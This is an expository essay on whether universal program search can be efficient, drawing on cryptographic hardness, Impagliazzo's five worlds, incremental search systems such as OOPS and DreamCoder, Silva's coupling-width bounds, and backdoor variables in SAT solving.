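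An efficient searcher nevertheless cannot do noticeably better than guessing. Suppose one could learn from examples to predict new values correctly 51% of the time. Someone could then find out whether a black box contained $g_s$ or coin tosses by training the searcher on the box and testing it on fresh inputs, as in the proof of the Ingenia theorem. The searcher would be right about half the time with coin tosses and clearly more often with $g_s$. But by definition no efficient observer can tell a pseudorandom function from coin tosses, so no such searcher exists. Trying every key would work, but at a billion keys a second it would take about $10^{22}$ years.

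A different representation would not help, because the argument applies to every efficient searcher, including one that first translates the problem into a better language. More memory would not help either, because an efficient learner cannot find a useful program of any length when the functions are pseudorandom. This differs from the construction behind the Ingenia theorem, where a learner could easily find a program that predicted the answers but was too long.

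Looks and Goertzel's four properties do not all hold here. If one bit of the key changes, about half of the answers change, so similar programs do not behave similarly. But the example satisfies the weak preference, given in their footnote, for small and fast programs that break down into parts. The program for $g_s$ repeats one simple step for each bit of the input. The search is hard because the searcher sees only the final result and so cannot test the steps separately.

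A better universal search would not remove the hardness either. The running time of Levin's method doubles with each extra bit of program. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) proved that if this slowdown could be made polynomial in the program's length, then P = NP. Every satisfiable formula has a program, not much longer than the formula itself, that contains a satisfying assignment and prints it immediately. A search with only a polynomial slowdown would match this program's speed up to a polynomial factor, so it would solve every satisfiable formula in polynomial time.

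### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Since nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, any of which might be ours. To compare them, he imagined a Professor Grouse who wants to humiliate his pupil, the young Carl Friedrich Gauss, with problems Gauss cannot solve.

| World | NP hard in the worst case | NP hard on average | One-way functions | Public-key encryption |
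|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | no | no | no | no |
| Heuristica | yes | no | no | no |
| Pessiland | yes | yes | no | no |
| Minicrypt | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Cryptomania | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In Algorithmica, Grouse cannot stump Gauss, because Grouse has to be able to show the class a correct answer and Gauss can find any answer that is easy to check. Program search is easy too, since a computer can find the simplest efficient program that agrees with a set of examples. Impagliazzo thought that a computer could then learn English grammar just from examples of correct and incorrect sentences, provided that people use some simple algorithm to tell them apart.

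In Heuristica, hard problems exist but are hard to find. Grouse might need a week to think of a problem that Gauss cannot solve in a day. This world would suit Looks and Goertzel because, for NP problems, they would only need to assume that the distribution P is samplable.

Impagliazzo saw two complications. The time needed to solve a problem in Heuristica can depend on how long it took to produce the problem, and one solution often leads to the next problem. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as producing it. If the first problem took an hour to produce, the second appears after three hours, the third after nine, and the tenth after more than two years. An agent whose problems grow out of its own earlier solutions could face similarly growing delays.

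The other complication arises in designing minimal circuits, where the designer needs a way to check that a circuit computes the right function. In Heuristica, such a method may work on most circuits but fail on the minimal ones, which are the ones the designer wants. A search for the shortest program could fail in the same way.

In Pessiland, Grouse can set problems that Gauss cannot solve, but Grouse cannot solve them either. If he generated a problem and its answer together from random bits, Gauss could work backward from the problem to the bits and read off the answer. So if someone makes up a problem by writing a random program and showing what it does, a general method can usually find a program that does the same. The method may still fail on problems that nobody made up from a known solution.

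Grouse finally wins in Minicrypt. He picks a number x, applies a one-way function f, and asks Gauss for any number that f maps to the same result. In Cryptomania he can also agree on the answer with his favourite pupil in front of Gauss, without Gauss learning it. The difference between these two worlds matters greatly for cryptography but little for program search, because pseudorandom functions exist in both.

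Impagliazzo thought Cryptomania was the closest to the real world because RSA seemed secure. More than thirty years later, researchers still do not know which world is the real one, according to *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, a survey of the field by Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026).

### From the worst case to the average case

Ruling out Heuristica would require proving that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, some are also hard on average. The natural approach is to show how a solver that works on average could help solve every case. Bogdanov and Trevisan studied a simple form of this approach, in which all questions to the solver are fixed in advance and only its answers are used. They proved that if this form worked for NP-complete problems, it would contradict a standard conjecture in complexity theory, so it almost certainly fails.

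Hirahara avoided this obstacle by also using the assumption that the average-case solver is fast. He showed that if some NP problem takes more than $2^{cn/\log n}$ steps in the worst case for every constant c, then NP is hard on average in a slightly weaker sense than usual. This weaker sense means that some NP problem with samplable inputs has no algorithm that is fast on average and whose running time on each input can be quickly estimated in advance.

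This rules out one version of Heuristica, under an assumption stronger than P ≠ NP, but it does not show that program search is hard on the problems an agent meets. A worst-case result like the Ingenia theorem could still be irrelevant to those problems.

### Universal prediction and one-way functions

Solomonoff's predictor uses all programs, however slow they are. Impagliazzo and Levin asked whether an efficient algorithm could do something similar with a time limit. Let $M_T(x)$ be Solomonoff's prior for x when the computer, still fed with coin flips, stops after T steps. The predicted probability that the next digit is 0 is then

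$$\frac{M_T(x0)}{M_T(x)}$$

where x0 is x followed by a 0. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that an efficient algorithm can estimate $M_T$ if and only if there are no one-way functions. The estimate has to be as accurate as the user wants on nearly all data from any unknown source that runs in time T.

One direction is easy, because such an algorithm would learn to predict pseudorandom functions. For the other direction, turning coin flips into output is an easy computation, so if there are no one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can reverse it and find coin flips that produce x. To estimate the probability of x, the algorithm looks for such coin flips in random collections of increasing size. If one string of coin flips in a thousand produces x, the search will usually succeed once the collection has about a thousand members. (A short formula describes each collection, so the algorithm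 never has to list one.) The size at which the search starts to succeed gives a rough estimate of $M_T(x)$, which further work can refine.

It follows that an efficient version of Solomonoff's universal predictor is possible exactly when cryptography is impossible. Even then, the predictor may need a great deal of time to deal with sources whose programs are long. Coin flips produce a particular 50-bit program only about once in $2^{50}$ tries, so an algorithm that fails on a tiny share of all runs could fail on every run of that program.

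### Finding the shortest program for a random string

Liu and Pass linked one-way functions to program search even more directly, using $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints the n-bit string x within t(n) steps. They proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly hard on average", which means that for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets $K^t(x)$ wrong on at least 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The theorem holds for any polynomial time limit at least slightly greater than n, such as 1.01n, and also for algorithms that must print a shortest program instead of its length.

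In the proof, the candidate for a one-way function takes a number ℓ and a string of bits, runs the first ℓ bits as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who could invert this function could find a shortest program for a string z by looking for an input that gives 1 and z, then one that gives 2 and z, and so on until the first success. So if shortest programs are hard to find, the function is hard to invert at least some of the time, and a standard method turns it into a fully one-way function.

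The proof of the converse uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator's output has a short description, the generator plus its starting bits, while a truly random string almost never has one. An algorithm that computed $K^t$ for every string could therefore tell them apart. An algorithm that is right only on most strings might fail on all the generator's outputs, so Liu and Pass built a generator whose outputs are spread widely enough to prevent this.

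These are random strings, however. Fewer than one in a thousand 1,000-bit strings has a program shorter than 990 bits, so an algorithm that always answers "1,000" is nearly always close. It is hard to find the exact length and to recognize the few strings with shorter programs. An agent, by contrast, is mainly interested in data it can compress. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024), researchers have since linked one-way functions to the hardness of approximating Kolmogorov complexity on samplable distributions, which is closer to the agent's situation.

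### Learning in Pessiland

Impagliazzo and Levin's paper left the details of their prediction method for a later version. Hirahara and Nanashima (2023), in *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference*, developed the idea into a general framework for learning when there are no one-way functions. Impagliazzo had called Pessiland the worst of all possible worlds because it has hard problems but no cryptography to make use of them. Hirahara and Nanashima call it a "wonderland for machine learning" because one general method can solve many learning tasks there.

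In a more recent paper, *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, Hirahara and Nanashima construct a polynomial-time counterpart of Solomonoff's predictor. For any unknown randomized program that runs for t steps, it predicts the program's output in time polynomial in t. But the construction assumes that time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity is easy to compute, and by Liu and Pass's theorem this is false if one-way functions exist.

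Goldberg and colleagues compare five learning tasks, from universal prediction to much weaker forms of learning. They explain that the most general versions, which cover all efficient circuits or all samplable distributions, are intractable if the usual cryptographic conjectures are true. They think efficient algorithms are more likely to exist for narrower tasks, and that some of the same techniques could apply to those tasks.

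### The best estimate in limited time

An agent that cannot find the right program may still have to act on a guess. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed a standard for such guesses in their theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators. Like Levin's definition, it depends on the distribution of the problems. Let f(x) be the answer to question x, written as a number, such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. An efficient algorithm A is an optimal estimator if every other efficient algorithm B satisfies

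$$E\left[(A(x)-f(x))^2\right] \leq E\left[(B(x)-f(x))^2\right] + \text{a small error}$$

where the error shrinks as the problems get larger. For a new value of a pseudorandom function, always answering 1/2 is optimal, even though the key completely determines the value. Kosoy and Appel showed that optimal estimates behave much like expected values in ordinary probability theory. For example, adding the estimates for two quantities gives an optimal estimate for their sum.

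The theory defines precisely what it means to reason as well as possible about a given distribution in limited time. But even the best estimate possible in that time may be useless, as it is for pseudorandom functions, so the theory does not show that an agent will succeed on the problems it expects.

### What "realistic" has to mean

Looks and Goertzel's argument holds only if realistic problems, unlike pseudorandom functions, let an efficient searcher work out the solution from what it can observe.

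One possibility is that the hidden causes are easy to infer from the observations. A film of a thrown ball and an encrypted message both come from efficient processes, but the ball's speed and direction are much easier to recover than the encryption key. An agent that knows which process produced its observations, and can reverse that process, can make predictions without being able to reverse every efficient process. It samples hidden causes according to their probability given what it has seen so far, then runs the process forward. Even if one-way functions exist, the processes that matter to the agent may still be easy to reverse.

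It would also help if the agent could check parts of a solution separately. Long multiplication is much easier to learn from worked examples, which show every intermediate line and let the learner practise one step at a time, than from only the middle digit of each product, although the procedure is the same. Guerzhoy's point that people's notes could make their behaviour easier to learn relies on this difference.

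Problems set by an opponent may lack both properties, because the opponent can hide the solution. Looks and Goertzel can exclude code-breaking from P without giving up human-level intelligence, since people cannot break good codes either. Excluding all problems that involve competition or deception would be harder, because people deal with such problems every day.

Defining "realistic" this way could become circular, because "easy to work out from the observations" means nearly the same as "tractable". To avoid this, researchers would have to identify features of real problems that they can check without already having a searcher that solves those problems. One such feature is visible intermediate steps. Another is that changing one part of a problem affects only a few other parts.

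## How knowledge of the problems enters the search and what it costs

Even if real problems have features that make their solutions easy to find, a searcher needs information about those features to benefit from them. A designer can build this information into the representation, as Looks and Goertzel tried to do with normal forms, or the searcher can learn it from problems it has already solved. Either way, fitting a search to its problem distribution is worthwhile only if it takes less work than the search it saves.

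### Conceptual jump size

Ray Solomonoff had a measure for the saving. Suppose a searcher gives every program a probability P in advance, and the program that solves the current problem takes T steps to run. Levin's universal search then finds it in about

$$\frac{T}{P}$$

steps, apart from a constant factor. Grace Solomonoff, in *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, quotes his account of the idea. He called T/P the "conceptual jump size" of a problem, by analogy with human problem solving, and used it as a rough estimate of search costs before he learned of Levin's proof that a search could achieve it. He measured it at a particular point in the searcher's training, so a problem can be a huge jump for a beginner and a small one later.

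For example, suppose a subroutine takes 20 bits to write out, so a random program contains it at a given place with probability $2^{-20}$. After the subroutine helps to solve a problem, the searcher gives it a name that appears at a given place with probability $2^{-3}$. Every later program that uses the subroutine once becomes $2^{17}$, or about 131,000, times more likely, and the search for it is shorter by the same factor. If such a program takes 40 bits with the subroutine written out and runs for 1,000 steps, a computer that runs a billion steps a second finds it in about eight seconds instead of 13 days.

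The instructions' probabilities must add up to 1, so giving some probability to the new name lowers that of every other instruction. If the new name gets an eighth of the total, each of the others keeps seven eighths of its earlier probability. A program of twenty instructions that doesn't use the new name then takes $(8/7)^{20}$, or about 14, times as long to find.

Solomonoff wanted to use the measure to design training sequences, which are series of problems that lead a searcher to a difficult program in small jumps. The same computer would take 36,500 years to find a 60-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps. But if the program consists of three 20-bit parts, and a teacher first sets a problem for each part, each problem takes about a second. If each part then gets a probability of $2^{-3}$, finding the right combination takes less than a thousandth of a second. The whole search takes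 about three seconds because the search times for the parts are added instead of multiplied.

However, the teacher has to know what the parts are. Alex Solomonoff, whose ideas also appear in the notes, asked how a searcher could learn something that nobody knows. It could run short searches on every piece of data available and use any regularities it found as its training sequence. But there are a great many ways to divide data into pieces, and he expected this method to be very slow.

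### OOPS and the Tower of Hanoi

In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, Schmidhuber turned incremental search into a working system called OOPS. It solves a series of tasks in order and permanently stores each program that works. Later programs can call the stored ones, copy and edit them, or use them to change the probabilities of the instructions that follow.

For each new task, OOPS divides its time equally between two searches. The first considers only extensions of the most recent successful program and tests them only on the new task. It doesn't need to retest earlier tasks because the stored program already solves them and nothing added after it can interfere. The second search starts afresh and looks for a program that solves all the tasks so far.

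Schmidhuber calls a search bias-optimal if no program gets more than its probability times the total search time. If a program that solves the problem has probability P and takes T steps to run and test, such a search finds a solution within T/P steps, a quantity called the conceptual jump size. OOPS needs at most eight times as many steps, apart from some hardware overhead. Splitting its time between two searches, repeatedly doubling its time limit, and undoing the effects of failed programs can each add a factor of two.

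An earlier method by Schmidhuber and colleagues, adaptive Levin search, raised the probability of each successful program by an arbitrary amount and lowered the probabilities of the others, which could make later searches much slower. OOPS avoids this risk because its language includes, from the start, the instructions for reusing old programs, so storing another program does not lower the probability of programs that already worked.

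Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and n disks of different sizes, stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has $2^n - 1$ moves, which for 30 disks is more than a billion, but a short program can produce them all. It moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it, using the same procedure for the smaller stacks.

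With 71 instructions and a week on a personal computer of the early 2000s, OOPS could not solve the Tower of Hanoi for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then added two instructions and first gave it thirty easier tasks, which were to write n ones followed by n twos. OOPS found a general program for these in about 0.3 days. Within about three more days, it found a program that solved the Tower of Hanoi for every number of disks up to 30.

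Both tasks have short recursive solutions, meaning programs that call themselves, although the tasks look unrelated. The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probabilities of the instructions that occur in the earlier program, and the other seven solve the task. Given the earlier program, the whole solution had a probability of $9.3 \times 10^{-11}$. Without it, those seven instructions alone had a probability of $4.5 \times 10^{-14}$, about 2,000 times lower. The reported speed-up was roughly a thousandfold, from years to days.

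In this experiment the fitting took much less computation than the search it saved, since the easier tasks used less than 5% of all the computing steps. That figure excludes the contribution of Schmidhuber, who chose the training tasks and acknowledged building in "substantial prior bias" by making the instructions for the puzzle easy to reach and by telling the system how many disks there were. The choice of instructions can matter more than the training did. In a language of only seven equally likely instructions that included the ones needed, the working part would have had a probability of about one in 824,000, which is 13,000 times the probability that OOPS reached by learning, though such a language might be useless for other problems.

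OOPS also cannot generate its own easier tasks, and solving a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than solving the final task alone. Its stored solutions did not help even in finding the first general program for ones and twos.

Faster computers make only slightly larger jumps possible. Schmidhuber estimated that a computer with the mass of the Sun, working at the physical limits of computation, might find within a minute an additional 200-bit program that runs for $10^{20}$ steps. He expected additional programs of 300 bits to remain out of reach for centuries.

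### Learning a library

OOPS stores whole programs, but often only part of a solution is worth reusing. Library learning finds these parts and adds them to the language as new instructions. It automates the compressive abstraction that Looks and Goertzel proposed.

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, is the best-known example. It repeated three steps. First, it searched for programs that solved a set of problems. Then it rewrote the solutions to expose shared pieces, and added a piece to its library of instructions if this made the library and the solutions shorter in total. Finally, it trained a neural network to predict which instructions a new problem would need, partly on problems it made up by running random programs. In tests with lists of numbers, it learned functions for filtering a list, finding the largest number and finding the nth largest. With these,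 sorting became a short program that takes the largest number, then the second largest, and so on.

Whether a new instruction is worth adding depends on the problem distribution. Suppose a language has 13 equally likely symbols, and every problem is solved by a program of 17 symbols. A designer adds a fourteenth symbol that stands for a sequence of six existing ones. Programs that contain the sequence once shrink to 12 symbols, and a search through all strings of the right length finds them about 150,000 times faster. For the other programs, the search takes 3.5 times as long because there are more strings to try. The average search time falls only if more than about 72% of the problems have programs that contain the sequence.

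Giving the new symbol a small probability is safer. If its probability is 1% and the other symbols share the rest equally, searches that need it are still 43,000 times faster, while other searches take only 19% longer. The average search time then falls if at least 16% of the problems need the symbol. DreamCoder's neural network reduces the slowdown further by giving an instruction a high probability only on problems where it looks useful. But the network must be trained, and it helps only if the problems give some sign of what their solutions contain.

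Systems that find programs for integer sequences also reuse their results, so part of the work for a new sequence has already been done on earlier ones. *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026) describes LODA, a system with some 150,000 programs for sequences in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Its programs can call programs found earlier, and part of its search modifies existing ones. Gauthier and Urban's system has no library of this kind, but it trains its neural network on the programs it has found for other sequences.

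### Search that sees only a score

Many search methods evaluate a candidate program only by running it and measuring how much of the target it reproduces. Silva calls this "search by score". Examples include universal search, evolutionary methods and simulated annealing, which makes random edits and gradually becomes less likely to accept ones that lower the score.

Two locks each have five dials of eight digits. On the first, every dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, so someone can set the dials one by one in at most 35 turns. The second gives no sign until all five digits are right. Even someone who knows that every dial is now in the wrong position has $7^5$, or 16,807, combinations to try.

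In Silva's model, the dials are the choices left open in a program, such as which operation goes in each place. He calls them fields, and each can take d values. A set of fields is coupled if, from some starting program, changing only part of the set leaves the score as it was, but some change to the whole set improves it. The coupling width κ is the size of the largest coupled set. If m of the possible changes to the whole set improve the score, then in the worst case a search by score has to test on the order of

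$$\frac{(d-1)^{\kappa}}{m}$$

candidates before it finds an improvement. The proof imagines an opponent who decides where to put the improving changes. Tests that leave any coupled field at its starting value all give the same score, so they are no help. The opponent can keep rejecting the other candidates until almost none are left.

Silva's programs run on a simple machine with eight registers, which are places to store a number. Choosing registers therefore gives d = 8, and with a coupling width of 5 and one improving change, the bound is 16,807, the same as for the silent lock. For choosing operations, d is 54, and the same width gives $53^5$, about 418 million. A computer that tests a million candidates a second would need about seven minutes to test that many, and about two years if the width were 8.

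The length of the program matters less than how its parts are coupled. Silva describes a family of problems with k yes-or-no fields, coupled in blocks of κ, in which the best search by score needs $1 + (k/\kappa)(2^\kappa - 1)/2$ tests on average. With forty fields, this gives:

| Coupling width | Average number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 5 | 125 |
| 10 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | about 550 billion |

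Looks and Goertzel wanted small edits to make small changes in behaviour, but gave no bound on the search time when edits do not behave this way. Silva's result partly answers this by giving a lower bound on the worst-case effort of a search by score when small edits have no visible effect. It does not guarantee that a problem with a small coupling width is easy.

It also makes more precise the idea that a problem is easier if changing one part affects only a few others. The coupling width is at most one more than the treewidth of the graph that joins two fields whenever changing one alters how changing the other affects the score. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a tree. A tree has no closed loops and a treewidth of 1, so if the graph is a tree, the coupling width is at most 2. Computing the coupling width is NP-hard in general.

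### The conservation law

A designer can try to avoid this cost by encoding the problem differently, so that fewer fields are coupled. Silva proves that, under certain conditions, the new encoding takes at least as many bits to describe as it removes from the search:

$$\log_2 C \geq a\,K(s) - K(\varphi,\psi) - O(\log N)$$

K(φ, ψ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the two maps that translate between the old encoding and the new one. C is the number of candidates still to be tested in the worst case, and K(s) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the N-term target sequence s. The factor a is log(d − 1)/log(d), which is 0.995 when choosing among 54 operations.

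If the target has a complexity of 100 bits, the designer has to supply an encoding with a description of at least 70 bits, ignoring small corrections, to reduce the search to a billion candidates (about 30 bits). Each bit of structure the designer supplies cuts the remaining search at most in half.

If a program's shortest description has 100 bits, a 50-bit hint cannot leave only $2^{30}$ candidates. Specifying the program's position among those candidates would take 30 more bits, so the hint and the position together would describe the program in 80 bits.

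The law needs strong conditions:

- The score records only whether a candidate reproduces the whole target exactly, so there is no partial credit.
- A single program generates the target, and describing it takes as many bits as picking one candidate out of the whole search space.
- The new encoding has polynomial size, keeps the score and the pattern of coupling, and adds no new solutions.
- The program's control structure and choice of registers take only about log N bits to describe.

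Most practical searches break at least one of these conditions, because their scores give partial credit or many different programs solve the problem. Silva says that targets whose scores point towards the solution are easier than the worst case, and he has not proved the trade-off for problems with several solutions. The O(log N) term also hides a constant, which could matter for programs as short as 100 bits.

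### Paying once for many problems

The law may seem to count against Looks and Goertzel. If built-in knowledge saves no more bits of search than the bits needed to specify it, a good representation would only move the difficulty from the searcher to the designer.

But the law applies to each problem separately, and one piece of knowledge can serve many problems. Suppose an agent has to solve 1,000 problems, each of which needs a 100-bit program, and 70 of those bits are always the same. An agent that knows the shared bits has to search through $2^{30}$ candidates for each problem. At a million candidates a second, this takes 18 minutes per problem, or about 12 days for all of them. Without the shared bits, even the first problem would take far longer than the age of the universe. The law still holds for each problem, because 70 bits of structure and 30 bits of search make 100, but the agent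 needs to acquire the 70 bits only once.

This works only if the problems have something in common. Schmidhuber points out that most pairs of programs share no information, so a solution to one randomly chosen problem usually does not help with another. He argues that real-life problems are usually closely related, especially when a teacher sets them, and claims an advantage for OOPS only when they are related. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* makes a similar connection for neural network systems.

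The 2025 paper describes learning as capturing the algorithmic structure in past data, so that an agent needs less time to solve new tasks. It ties the best possible speed-up to the information a new task shares with that data.

The law also counts only the bits in a description of the knowledge, not the time needed to find them. Finding the 70 shared bits by blind search would take $2^{70}$ tests, or 37 million years at a million tests a second. A designer, a training sequence or evolution has to supply them in smaller pieces. Looks and Goertzel's view is therefore compatible with the law, but it needs a problem distribution with enough shared structure to justify the effort of learning it, and a feasible way to do so.

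### Reading the data instead of the score

A searcher can also avoid running exponentially many tests by working backward from the data. In one of Silva's examples, a program builds a number in k steps. At each step it doubles the running total and subtracts either 0 or 1, and the searcher must find which. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime, and every wrong combination scores zero. When k is 40, a search by score needs about 550 billion tests on average. But the searcher can work out all forty choices from the first term of the output, using a few arithmetic operations for each.

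Silva's system, OMNIS, includes a method of this kind called backward propagation. It first works out how the operations in a program must pass numbers to one another, then tests the few candidates that remain. Its running time is polynomial in the length of the sequence, but it finds only programs it can construct. Silva proves that when enough of the connections in a program are free, the method misses almost all the sequences that programs of that form can produce. If one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method has gaps of this kind, as the example of pseudorandom functions showed.

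Silva calls this giving up coverage, meaning that the method cannot find programs for some targets. Looks and Goertzel use "coverage" for whether a small enough program exists, and they weight each target by its probability. The difference matters because a method that misses almost all possible targets can still solve nearly every problem an agent meets, if the missed targets are rare in the agent's problem distribution.

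OMNIS combines backward propagation with several built-in searches, each for a particular type of program, and spends up to ten minutes on a sequence. Silva counts a program as a success only if it is shorter than the data and helps to predict a block of later terms withheld from the search. The prediction is a vote among the programs that fit, with more weight for shorter ones. Most of the test sequences came from the On-Line Encyclopedia and from cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all change according to a fixed local rule. OMNIS recovered programs for 2,383 of 3,914 candidate sequences. One of these sequences was the centre column of the chaotic automaton Rule 30. OMNIS found a 74.5-bit program for it and correctly predicted all 125 withheld terms.

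These results have limits. Rule 30 was among the 14 targets that Silva used while developing the system. He reduced the sequences from the encyclopedia to remainders after division by a small number, so OMNIS could succeed without finding the full sequence. For the exponents of the Mersenne primes, for example, it could only predict whether each one is odd or even, and all but the first are odd. The work is a single-author preprint, and Silva reports that Anthropic's Claude models helped him write the code and develop and check the proofs.

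Silva sees support for his lower bound in the search times, because OMNIS either found a program before the ten-minute limit or, with six exceptions, ran until the limit. This evidence is weak because the slowest success took 587 of the 600 seconds and, as he acknowledges, fixed deadlines inside the system affect the times. The experiment also does not test reuse, since Silva left the program library empty and carried nothing over from one sequence to the next. The only knowledge used across many problems was what he had built into the search methods himself.

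The success rate depends on how one counts the problems. Many automaton rules produce identical sequences, so the 3,914 candidates contain only 2,095 distinct targets, of which OMNIS solved 606. Its programs would solve 61% of the problems for an agent equally likely to meet any candidate, but only 29% for an agent equally likely to meet any distinct target.

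## Whether real problems have structure that search can use

Guerzhoy's ImageNet example and Silva's sequences each concern one kind of problem. Satisfiability, which is NP-complete, provides broader evidence because engineers have spent decades translating practical problems into logical formulae for general-purpose solvers.

### Large easy formulae and small hard ones

To check a chip design, an engineer can write a formula that is true exactly when its variables describe an input that makes the chip give a wrong answer. If a solver finds such a setting of the variables, the design has a fault. Delivery planning can also be written as a formula, with a variable for each move a truck might make. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses, all of which must be true. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or". Williams, Gomes and Selman (2003) reported in *Backdoors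 to Typical Case Complexity* that solvers of the time could handle formulae from planning and verification with up to a million variables and five million clauses. A million variables have about $10^{301{,}030}$ possible settings.

The same kind of solver can fail on a formula with 240 variables that asks for 16 pigeons to be placed in 15 holes, with no two in the same hole. Each variable stands for one pairing of a pigeon and a hole, and is true if that pigeon sits in that hole. Sixteen clauses require every pigeon to have a hole, and another 1,800 forbid two pigeons from sharing one. The task is obviously impossible, but most solvers in effect reason by resolution, a rule that combines "x or A" with "not x or B" to get "A or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the number of resolution steps needed to prove this impossible grows exponentially with the number of holes. Without special techniques,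 solvers tend to get stuck between ten and twenty holes.

The pigeon formula has plenty of structure, since all the pigeons are interchangeable and so are all the holes. Resolution cannot use this structure because it has no short way to count. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that a short proof exists if the solver may define new variables. This fits Looks and Goertzel's view that difficulty depends on the representation.

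### Backdoors

A typical solver alternates between guessing and simplifying. If it guesses that x1 is false, the clause "x1 or x2" forces x2 to be true, which may force other variables. Simplifying is fast, and the exponential running time comes from the guesses.

Williams and colleagues call a set of variables a backdoor if some setting of them lets the fast simplification find a solution. In a strong backdoor, every setting lets the simplification either find a solution or show that no solution has that setting. A solver can therefore also use a strong backdoor to prove that a formula has no solution.

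Delivery plans suggest why backdoors might be small. Once the variables for the trucks' moves are set, simple deductions give the location of every package at every moment. Relatively few variables represent real choices, and the rest only record the consequences of those choices.

Williams and colleagues looked for backdoors in five practical formulae:

| Formula | Variables | Backdoor variables | Settings of the backdoor |
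|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery plan (logistics.d) | 6,783 | 12 | 4,096 |
| Adder circuit (3bitadd32) | 8,704 | 53 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| Processor pipeline (pipe_01) | 7,736 | 23 | about 8.4 million |
| Latin square (qg_30_1) | 1,235 | 14 | 16,384 |
| Latin square (qg_35_1) | 1,597 | 15 | 32,768 |

Someone who knew the 12 backdoor variables of the delivery plan would have to try at most 4,096 settings, instead of about $10^{2042}$ for all the variables. But the adder has 53 backdoor variables, and trying every setting of them at a million a second would take 285 years.

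A solver also has to find the backdoor. There are about $2 \times 10^{37}$ ways to choose 12 variables out of 6,783, and trying every setting of each choice would take about $8 \times 10^{40}$ tests, which makes this method useless for the delivery plan. Williams and colleagues proved that it is still exponentially faster than trying all settings of all variables, provided the backdoor contains less than about 23% of the variables.

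Real solvers use rules of thumb, such as branching first on the variable that simplifies the formula most. Suppose such a rule picks a backdoor variable half the time, and the solver then guesses its value correctly half the time. The solver will get both the variable and the value right twelve times in a row about once in 17 million tries, so if it restarts after short attempts, it will probably succeed within some tens of millions of them. In general, if the rule has a constant chance of picking a backdoor variable and the size of the backdoor grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of variables, a solver that restarts needs only polynomial time. Williams and colleagues believed this case was the closest to how effective solvers behave. Small backdoors would also explain why a solver may finish a formula in seconds on one run and fail to finish it on the next, depending on its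 early random choices.

### How much backdoors explain

Williams and colleagues made these measurements by running a solver called Satz-rand on five formulae and recording the smallest number of variables it had to set before simplification solved the rest of the formula. All five formulae have solutions, and Satz-rand solved them all. The previous generation of solvers had failed on the same formulae. A small backdoor is therefore partly a description of the solver's success rather than an independent cause of it.

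Gaspers and Szeider (2011), in *Backdoors to Satisfaction*, separate finding a backdoor from using it to solve the problem. Either step can be hard. *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) shows that some families of formulae have strong backdoors that are easy to find, yet deciding whether the formulae have solutions is NP-complete. The backdoors in such a family must be too large for a solver to try all their settings, unless P = NP.

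*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (2012) describes Yannet Interian's result that, for certain natural solving methods, random formulae with three variables per clause almost always have only large backdoors, whose size is proportional to the number of variables. Small backdoors are therefore a special property of some formulae. They also make a solution compressible, because the formula and the values of the 12 backdoor variables are enough to recover the value of every variable in the delivery plan.

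Researchers have also tried other measures. *Strong Backdoors to Bounded Treewidth SAT* (2012) is about finding a few variables that, once set, leave a formula of low treewidth, meaning its remaining parts connect almost like a tree. In *The Backdoor Key* (2004), Ruan, Kautz and Horvitz found that the share of a backdoor taken up by a certain subset, its "key", predicted difficulty well in some structured domains. There is strong evidence that industrial formulae are easier than the worst case, but Vijay Ganesh and Moshe Vardi, who reviewed the field in 2020, did not think any measure yet explained why solvers do so well on them.

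*An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* suggests that the small backdoors may arise because the people who design complex systems reuse the same patterns. It adds that a small backdoor may even be a sign of an inefficient design. If designers are the source of the structure, we can learn little from the success of solvers about problems that nobody designed.

### Locality and symmetry in physics

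Henry Lin, Max Tegmark and David Rolnick argued in *Why Does Deep and Cheap Learning Work So Well?* (2017) that nature is also a source of structure. They claimed that neural networks can approximate the functions people care about with exponentially fewer parameters than a generic function needs, because the laws of physics tend to produce functions with a few simplifying properties. These functions are often low-degree polynomials in which each quantity interacts only with its neighbours and the same rule applies everywhere.

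For example, a general quadratic function of the pixels in a square, million-pixel picture has about 500 billion coefficients, most of them for pairs of pixels. If only adjacent pixels may interact, about four million remain. If the function also treats every part of the picture alike and doesn't distinguish horizontal from vertical, only four remain: a constant, and one coefficient each for single pixels, their squares and adjacent pairs.

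They also argued that the world often produces data in a series of simple steps, which suits networks with many layers. For example, a network with one hidden layer needs at least $2^n$ neurons to multiply n numbers to any desired accuracy, while a deep network can do it with about 4n. Multiplying twenty numbers would therefore take over a million neurons with one hidden layer, compared with about 80 in a deep network.

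The main objection is that these results concern how large a network has to be, not whether training can find the right one. Simple physical laws can also produce hard problems. A spin glass is a collection of tiny magnets that each interact with their neighbours. Francisco Barahona proved in 1982 that finding its lowest-energy state is NP-hard on a three-dimensional grid. Adding symmetry does not make problems easy in general either. Conway's Game of Life applies one local rule to every cell of a grid, but patterns in it can carry out any computation, including encryption.

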